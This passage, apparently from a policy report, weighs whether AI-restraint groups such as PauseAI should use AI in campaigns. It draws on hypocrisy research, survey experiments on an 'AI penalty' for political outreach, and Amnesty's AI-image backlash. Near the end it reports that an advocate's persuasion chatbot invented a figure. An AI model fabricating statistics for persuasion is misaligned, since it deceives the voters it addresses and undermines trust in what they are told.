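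Tripling is a generous assumption. Chen and colleagues' estimates of the cost per persuaded voter imply that chatbots multiply effectiveness by only about 1.4 to 2.1. At those values, abstaining advocates' share would fall from 25 per cent to between 14 and 20 per cent, a smaller loss than in the table. In general, if AI multiplies effectiveness by *k*, adoption backfires when the discount *d* exceeds 1 − 1/*k*. Adoption would therefore backfire if exposure made people discount the messages by more than 26 per cent at the lower value of *k*, or 52 per cent at the higher one.

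The starting budgets matter as well. With the midterm totals of $63 million and $54 million, the side favouring regulation would begin with 54 per cent of the combined spending. If only its opponents tripled their effectiveness, its effective share would drop to 28 per cent. Abstaining would therefore leave even the richer side well behind if AI were that effective, but nobody has shown that it triples the effect of a whole campaign.

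### What the model leaves out

The formula counts only a group's AI messages, but a scandal can also damage work that never involved AI, such as ControlAI's briefings for lawmakers. Suppose a group spends half its budget on messages that AI can improve and half on meetings that it can't, and using AI raises the group's total effort from 1 to 2. If exposure makes people distrust the whole group, a discount of one half wipes out the gain, compared with two thirds when the formula counts only the messages.

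Other groups may suffer too. If one of ten equal restraint groups adopts AI and triples its effort, the movement's total rises from 10 to 12. If a scandal at that group then makes all ten groups a sixth less effective, the total falls back to 10, and the other nine have lost support through no fault of their own.

The formula also gives far too little weight to the chance of ruin, because it averages the outcomes. Suppose advocates who adopt AI have an even chance of exposure, and exposure would destroy all their credibility. Their average share would be halfway between 25 per cent and zero, or 12.5 per cent, which is still more than the 10 per cent they would get without AI. But a movement that loses all its credibility can't campaign again next year, and a pause would need defenders for a long time.

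The formula doesn't measure the effect on public debate. When both sides adopt AI, advocates' share stays at 25 per cent while the total effort aimed at voters and officials triples from 4 to 12. Officials have three times as much to read and no better idea of what people think. Some will stop reading, and a nurse who wrote her own letter loses her chance to be heard, although she never joined the contest. The formula also doesn't account for whether the extra messages are true, so an invented statistic counts the same as an accurate one.

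It also assumes that an equal share benefits both sides equally. NDTV Profit notes that blocking a federal law is easier than passing one, since a bill needs both houses of Congress and can still be vetoed. If AI fills legislators' inboxes with conflicting messages and they put off a decision, a proposed pause fails. Opponents of regulation could therefore gain even if neither side persuades anyone.

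The advantage shifts to restraint advocates when their opponents are the ones who need a new law. Leading the Future and Build American AI ran a $10 million campaign for Congress to override state AI rules, which stay in place if Congress deadlocks. The Senate rejected an earlier attempt 99 to 1 in 2025, according to Tech Oversight Project. Restraint advocates defending a state law therefore have less need to match their opponents' tools than those asking Congress for a pause.

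## Whether using AI discredits the call for AI restraint

A restraint group's gain from matching its opponents' tools depends partly on how much people discount its messages when they learn that AI wrote them. They may discount messages from a group that campaigns about AI more than those from one that campaigns about gas heaters, because opponents can call the AI group hypocritical. PauseAI restricts its members' use of AI to avoid this charge. Whether the charge is fair depends on what the advocate has asked others to do.

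### What restraint advocates ask of others

PauseAI and ControlAI want governments to stop companies from building AI systems much more powerful than today's. An advocate who uses an existing chatbot to draft a leaflet about this isn't doing anything she wants to ban.

This defence becomes harder to make each year because chatbots keep improving. An advocate who wanted development to stop at GPT-4 in 2023 but now writes her leaflets with a 2026 model is using a system that would not exist if she had got her way. She can fairly reply that boycotting it won't undo it, and that people who opposed a motorway may still drive on it once it opens. But if she pays for each new model in the week of its release, some people will doubt that she strongly opposes their development.

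Someone who asks the public to stop using AI can't make this defence. A union of illustrators would contradict itself if it advertised a boycott of AI art with AI art. Using AI art can also embarrass restraint groups that don't want a boycott, because they need allies who worry mainly about jobs. It would be awkward to show those allies a poster made with AI to save an illustrator's fee.

An advocate contradicts herself most plainly when she warns that AI will manipulate the public and then secretly uses AI to persuade it. She is doing what she says is wrong to the people she says she is protecting. An openly labelled chatbot is harder to judge. The label removes the contradiction if she objects to deception, but not if she objects to machines changing millions of minds, even honestly, because her chatbot would do the same if it succeeded.

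### Standing to blame

A hypocrite's accusation can still be true, so many philosophers treat hypocrisy as a loss of standing. In their view, the hypocrite is no longer entitled to make the accusation because she excuses herself from a rule that she applies to others.

Restraint advocates blame AI companies for recklessness and warn the public of a danger. Only the blame depends on the advocates' moral standing. If reporters discover that an advocate secretly used bots, she can hardly accuse a company of manipulating people, but the evidence about what advanced AI might do hasn't changed. In practice, voters will still take her warning less seriously, because most of them can't check claims about training runs and have to decide whom to trust.

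In *The function of hypocrisy norms*, Schaefer and Jeffers explain objections to hypocrisy by their function in a community. People need to rely on what others signal about their morals, and a norm against hypocrisy discourages false signals. According to University at Buffalo's *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy* (2025), this account helps distinguish proper charges of hypocrisy, which help keep moral communication honest, from political misuse, which may only attract attention.

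Suppose an industry spokesman reveals that a restraint group used ChatGPT to draft a leaflet about a treaty on computing power. If the group never claimed or implied that it avoided AI, the spokesman has no false impression to correct, and his charge of hypocrisy fails this test. The same charge would be fair against a group that condemned AI manipulation while using AI to invent constituents.

It is harder to tell what a group has implied than what it has said. PauseAI says it is not anti-AI, but someone who knows only its name could easily assume that its members don't use chatbots. That person might feel misled by an AI-written email from PauseAI even though the group had said nothing false.

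### Why people dislike hypocrites

Experiments suggest that such assumptions matter. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) tested whether people dislike hypocrites for falsely signalling that they behave morally. They found that condemning a bad act makes someone appear morally good, and does so more convincingly than claiming outright to behave well. People also judged hypocrites more harshly than those who lied directly about their own morals. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes one of the studies, which gave 619 people four scenarios each. Jordan explains there that hypocrites use condemnation to gain a reputation they don't deserve.

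The most useful finding for restraint advocates concerns "honest hypocrites", who condemn an act and admit that they do it themselves. People thought them no worse than those who did the same thing without condemning it, ZME Science (2017) reports. A restraint group could likewise say openly that it translates its leaflets with AI and still wants a treaty. It should then avoid the extra dislike people feel toward hypocrites. It could still face disapproval for using AI translation, because the finding compares honest hypocrites with other wrongdoers, not with people who did nothing wrong.

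Not disclosing its own use of AI is riskier for a campaign than it looks. If condemning something by itself suggests that the speaker behaves well, a group that attacks AI persuasion without mentioning its own AI tools may mislead people even if everything it publishes is true.

Being open about using AI may also reduce trust in a campaign. Huppert and colleagues, who studied people with nuanced positions on honesty, write for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that hypocrisy has bad consequences but that admitting to moral nuance is even worse. A campaign that says "We use AI for some things and not for others" is taking a nuanced position. It would probably earn more trust by saying "We never use AI", at least until someone found a volunteer using a chatbot to edit a press release.

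PauseAI's rule against publishing AI-generated content is fairly easy to explain, but a hostile reporter could present the automatic translation on its website as a breach. A group in this position would do better to disclose the exception before someone else finds it.

Climate campaigners have faced a similar problem. Experiments by Shahzeen Attari and colleagues found that people consider climate researchers less credible after learning of the researchers' large carbon footprints. The researchers in those experiments were advising people to use less energy, so the closest parallel is with advocates who ask the public to give up AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to argue against future systems is more like a climate scientist who flies to a conference to argue against new coal mines. Many people may still call that scientist a hypocrite, and advocates can lose support over the same charge even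 when they are in the right.

### The AI penalty

Even an advocate who has never criticised AI may lose trust by using it, because people may dislike hearing about politics from a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured this AI penalty in February and March 2026 with 1,800 people each in the United States and the United Kingdom.

Each participant named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then imagined hearing from a campaign on the opposite side. They read, at random, that either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot had contacted them. The campaigner or chatbot either shared information and answered questions, leaving participants to make up their own minds, or tried to change their opinion with persuasion techniques and arguments adapted to their concerns. Participants then rated this kind of outreach on scales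 from 1 to 7.

The table gives the average effect of using AI instead of a human, and of persuading instead of informing. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

| Rating (1 to 7) | AI, US | AI, UK | Persuading, US | Persuading, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Threat to one's freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
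| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid campaigns in future | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the sponsor | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

The last row matters most to a restraint group. It averages responses to four statements about whether the organisation is untrustworthy, deserves support, should be held accountable by the public and harms its own cause. Using AI worsened this average by 0.55 points in the US and 0.48 in the UK, or about two fifths of a standard deviation, and worsened it more than openly trying to persuade people did. These are moderate effects from a single short description, and a campaign would normally contact people more than once.

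Persuasion seemed to bother people because it made them feel pressured, and AI because it struck them as improper. When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch analyzed responses to the statement that this "is not how campaigns should operate" separately, AI had a larger effect than persuasion in both countries. They had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the table.

AI did not lower people's average willingness to take part. That willingness had little room to fall, since it averaged 3.58 in the US and 3.80 in the UK, both below the midpoint of the scale. Still, the result means that a campaign can't judge the damage to its reputation by how many conversations it has. A chatbot might attract as many people as volunteers would but leave them thinking worse of the organisation behind it.

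A group also can't avoid the penalty by telling its chatbot only to inform. In Britain, using AI instead of a human worsened views of the sponsor by 0.63 points when it gave information and by 0.33 when it tried to persuade. The American figures were 0.62 and 0.49, a difference that could be due to chance. Persuasion already annoyed people when a human did it, so AI had less room to make things worse. Compared with a human doing the same job, a bot that answered questions about AI risk could therefore lose a group more goodwill than one that argued for a pause. People still viewed AI that tried to persuade them least favorably overall.

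### How fear of AI affects the penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked how dangerous people thought AI was. They averaged answers to four statements about widespread unemployment, losing control over one's life, unintended military escalation and existential threats to humanity. The average score was 5.15 out of 7 in the US and 5.07 in the UK.

The more dangerous people thought AI was, the more they held its use against the sponsor. For someone with a risk score of *s*, the estimated penalty is:

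- 0.59 + 0.13 × (*s* − 5.15) in the US
- 0.47 + 0.17 × (*s* − 5.07) in the UK

An American with a score of 3 would therefore rate the sponsor about 0.31 points worse for using AI, and one with a score of 7 about 0.83 points worse. In the UK, the penalties at those scores are 0.12 and 0.80 points. The people who fear AI most are a restraint group's most likely supporters, so a group that used AI would lose the most goodwill among the people it most needs.

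A successful campaign might even increase the penalty it faces for using AI. If a restraint group's chatbot convinced an American sceptic that AI threatens humanity, she would have more reason to object to the chatbot. But the experiment doesn't establish that this would happen, because Jungherr and Rauchfleisch randomly assigned people to human or AI outreach, not to levels of fear. People who already fear AI may differ from new converts in other ways. They were also harsher on outreach in general. In the US, each extra point of perceived risk was associated with a view of the sponsor about 0.3 points worse. The formulas also assume a linear relationship, which may not hold at the ends of the scale.

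Fear of AI also affected Americans' willingness to talk. By the same kind of calculation, Americans with a risk score of 3 were 0.32 points more willing to talk with a chatbot than with a person, while those with a score of 7 were 0.28 points less willing. This split is not visible in the average, which was roughly zero. There was no clear sign of it in Britain.

British participants who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively well to the idea of talking with AI. This somewhat supports the hope that AI can bring in people whom ordinary campaigning puts off, although they would still think less of the chatbot's sponsor.

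### Would a restraint group pay the same penalty?

Participants in the experiment imagined contact with campaigns they disagreed with, mostly on familiar subjects such as the cost of living, immigration, healthcare and climate change. A restraint group often writes to people who already agree with it, and they may be more forgiving. But a restraint group that uses a chatbot can be accused of hypocrisy, unlike an immigration campaign that does the same. The penalty for a restraint group could therefore be smaller or larger than half a point.

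They also concern a machine that contacts voters, which is more conspicuous than a volunteer having AI draft a letter, then checking and signing it. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) offers some evidence on these less conspicuous uses from a survey of 1,199 Americans in April 2024. About 70 per cent thought using AI for astroturfing on social media violated campaign norms. Smaller majorities said the same of using it for writing (55 per cent) and transcription (53 per cent). Even using AI to help decide where to send staff and money bothered 48 per cent.

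Respondents therefore distinguished less sharply between deception and ordinary office work than a restraint group might hope. Some may have objected to any use of AI in politics. The survey is also two and a half years old, and people who now use AI at work may mind it less in a campaign.

### When AI deception increased support for a halt

Jungherr and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results might appeal to a cynical advocate of AI restraint. In June 2024, they divided 1,985 Americans into four groups. Three groups read about campaigns that used AI to deceive voters, reach them or run their own operations, and the fourth read nothing. Everyone then said whether they supported stopping AI. According to an earlier version of the article (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025), the statement they responded to called for an immediate halt to "the development, training, and use of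 powerful AI systems".

Support was 29 per cent in the group that read nothing and 38 per cent in the group that read about deception. With about 500 people in each group, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 3 to 15 percentage points. Reading about deception did not significantly change how people rated the political parties.

A second experiment tested this more directly by naming the party responsible. It involved 4,451 people, split almost evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates and some about the same behaviour by Republicans. Partisans thought worse of the conduct but not of their own party, and independents thought no worse of either party. Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party was responsible.

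Even if AI deception makes people want to stop AI and doesn't hurt the parties that use it, a restraint group could still lose support by getting caught. A party has a reputation built over decades, so a story about one candidate's fake video adds little to what voters already think of it. Partisan loyalty can't fully explain voters' leniency, because independents were just as lenient, but familiarity might. Most voters have never heard of PauseAI, so for them it would be more like the unnamed organisation in the 2026 experiment, which lost about half a point for using AI openly.

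The parties in the experiment also weren't the ones warning about AI. Voters who learn that a candidate faked a video can conclude that AI is dangerous. If a restraint group faked it, they can conclude the same thing, which would help the call for a halt, or decide that the group made up the danger too, which would hurt it. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by attributing the same fake to a party, an AI company or a restraint group, then measuring support for a pause and trust in the people who propose one.

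A restraint group doesn't need to deceive anyone to get the effect that Jungherr and colleagues found, because their participants had only read a description of deception. The group could send people an accurate account of the fake reporters at Acutus, and it would risk nothing if a journalist looked into it.

The findings may be more worrying for opponents of regulation. If reporters exposed a committee that had secretly used AI to fight regulation, the committee might keep its supporters but increase public support for a halt. If the alleged fake "doomer" accounts made people want stricter rules, they set back their sponsors' cause, even if nobody punished the sponsors.

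This benefit to restraint advocates could easily be temporary, because people gave their answers soon after reading a short text. Jungherr and colleagues point to gun control in the United States, where legislators have not acted despite years of strong public concern. They treat the increase in support as symbolic pressure on lawmakers and don't predict that a law will follow.

### Amnesty's images of Colombia

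Amnesty International faced a backlash in 2023 after it marked the second anniversary of protests in Colombia by posting AI-generated images on social media. One showed police officers manhandling a woman. Amnesty had documented serious abuses by Colombian police during the protests, but the people in this image were not real. TechHQ's *Amnesty International faces backlash for use of AI-generated images* describes warped faces, out-of-date uniforms and a flag with its colours in the wrong order.

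Amnesty had disclosed its use of AI in a small line in the corner that read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence", according to Irish Legal News' *Amnesty criticised over use of AI-generated images*. It also had a serious reason for using AI, since protesters could still face prosecution and many had covered their faces to avoid identification. Willison (2023) notes that a spokesperson told VICE the images allowed Amnesty to cover the events "without endangering anyone who was present".

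Critics objected anyway, including some who supported Amnesty's cause. The media scholar Roland Meyer wrote that he fully supported the cause but thought the means "profoundly wrong", as PetaPixel's *‘It Devalues Photographers’* (2023) reports. Juancho Torres, a photojournalist in Bogotá, asked what credibility an organisation has once it starts publishing AI-generated images. Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights video network WITNESS, was concerned that journalists and human rights defenders would have to prove that their recordings were real, and that governments could prepare the public to dismiss embarrassing ones as fakes.

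Amnesty took the images down. Erika Guevara Rosas, its director for the Americas, said it didn't want the criticism to distract from the victims and their calls for justice. She also said Amnesty took the criticism seriously and wanted to understand the ethical problems better, according to TechSpot. Amnesty had no policy for or against AI images at the time, according to Gizmodo.

The case is good evidence that a label and an honourable reason may not prevent a backlash. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, because the critics predicted that Amnesty would lose credibility but did not measure trust or donations. The documented harm is that Amnesty withdrew the posts, and that people argued about AI on an anniversary when Amnesty wanted them to think about police violence.

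The label did not address the critics' complaint, which was that an organisation whose work depends on evidence had used an invented picture where they expected evidence. It told people that the picture was synthetic, which many could see from the faces. Amnesty could have protected the protesters with a drawing or a blurred photograph, and Gregory said that there were many other ways to show abuses without exposing people.

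A restraint group runs a similar risk when it uses an AI image to illustrate something that is supposed to be happening now. An AI picture of a laid-off translator may make people wonder whether the group couldn't find a real one. An AI picture of a protest crowd is worse, because it also exaggerates the group's support. A picture of a city after a future disaster is less likely to mislead, since nobody could have photographed it. But it would still be an AI image from a group that warns about AI, and PauseAI's rule against publishing AI images would exclude it.

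### AI as the subject of the message

Using AI can help an advocate who wants the audience to notice the AI itself. ControlAI's clone of a Sky News reporter's voice was direct evidence for its warning about deepfakes, and because she had consented, it didn't contradict the message. By describing the clone herself, she then spread the warning to an audience that ControlAI would otherwise have had to pay to reach.

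Samin's chatbot falls between that demonstration and Amnesty's pictures. It is openly an AI and may help show how well AI can argue, but it is also meant to convince users by what it tells them about extinction. The figure it invented would have embarrassed any campaign, but such a mistake is more damaging for a group that says AI systems are unreliable, because opponents can use it against the group and supporters can cite it as proof that the group is right, without either learning anything about the risk of extinction.

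These are single incidents, and they don't show how the wider public reacted. But they do suggest which uses of AI a restraint group could most easily give up. PauseAI can do without synthetic images, since a volunteer with a phone can photograph a real march. Giving up AI translation would be harder, because readers in some countries might then have nothing from PauseAI in their own language.
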